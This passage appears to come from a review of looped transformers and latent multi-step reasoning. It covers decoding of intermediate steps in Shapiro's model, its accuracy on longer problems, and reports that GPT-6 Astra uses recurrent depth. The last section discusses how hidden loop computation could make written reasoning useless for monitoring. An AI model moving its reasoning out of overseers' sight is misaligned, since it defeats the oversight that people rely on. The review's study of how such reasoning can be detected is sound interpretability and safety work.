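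For the last 1,000 training updates, Shapiro graded only the final answer. The intermediate states still decoded correctly in 625 of 640 cases. Shapiro then ran the loop past the requested number of steps. The state moved on to the next name in the chain in 357 of 384 cases and stayed at the answer in only one. A second version, which kept the original weights and trained about 6 million additional ones, scored 636 of 640 and 380 of 384 on the same two tests.

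The first result is weak evidence about what networks learn without being trained on intermediate steps. Earlier training had rewarded exactly the values that Shapiro later decoded, using the same decoder. By the time that reward stopped, the model already answered well, so a loss on the final answer put little pressure on its intermediate states to change. The result shows that 1,000 updates did not erase the steps. The staircase of Sesodia and colleagues is more informative on this point because it formed without any such reward.

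Continuing past the answer is better evidence, since it rules out a model that finds the answer and stops. But the training also included longer problems, on which the later iterations had to produce later names. If the model ignores the requested number, running a three-step problem for a fourth iteration is the same task as a four-step problem. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't use the requested number to decide when to stop, but not that each new name comes from applying the rule to the current one. Testing the second claim would require a donor with a different rule table.

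Accuracy on longer problems suggests that the operation changes with depth. A version trained on problems of up to 12 steps was 97.7% accurate at 12 steps, 70.3% at 18 and 10.9% at 22. If every iteration had the same small, independent chance of error, accuracy would have fallen only to about 96.6% at 18 steps and 95.8% at 22. The state probably moves away from the states seen in training, as it did when Wu, Hu and Zhang applied their maps repeatedly.

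The steps also transferred poorly to other wording. Before any training on sentences, the main version solved 17.4% of problems that described the same task as people handing over a token and 20.3% of those that described it as following contacts. After training on sentences, it solved 86.0% and 79.0%. Extra iterations could also harm unrelated abilities. On a test of science questions, an earlier version answered 155 correctly with one iteration and 71 with eight.

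Shapiro's model is still useful for checking the tests, because its training set which value should appear after each iteration. A lens or probe should find the names in order. Skipping an iteration should leave the answer one name short, and copying a state from one run into another should make the second run continue from the first run's name. If a method fails on this model, its failure to find steps in Huginn is little evidence that they are absent.

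Success would be less informative because training made the model store each intermediate name in the same form as a final answer, which makes it easy for a lens to find. Checking for false positives would also require a model trained on the values of a different algorithm, such as pointer doubling.

### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

These studies all used models whose hidden states researchers can inspect. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped model. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article with an introduction, traces the claim that Astra is looped to The Information. Two days before the release, The Information cited inside information that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer, and that this could hide part or all of its reasoning.

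OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Neither statement rules out a loop. A block that runs twice, or a small block that runs several times, could stay within the factor of two. But the limit suggests that Astra can't perform far more sequential steps than GPT-4 before it writes a token.

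Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's coverage, says Astra's use of the technique is limited for now. It adds that, according to The Information, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. It also reports a warning from Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence enough to make written reasoning useless for monitoring.

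Raschka doubts that a loop explains why Astra writes shorter reasoning. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less space to correct them. He also sees no evidence that a loop made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

The claim that Astra loops therefore rests mainly on unnamed sources, and no public information specifies which layers would repeat or how often. Outsiders can measure how many hops Astra can follow without writing out intermediate steps, but a deep network with separate weights for each layer could be just as accurate. Telling the two apart would require access to the model's weights or hidden states.
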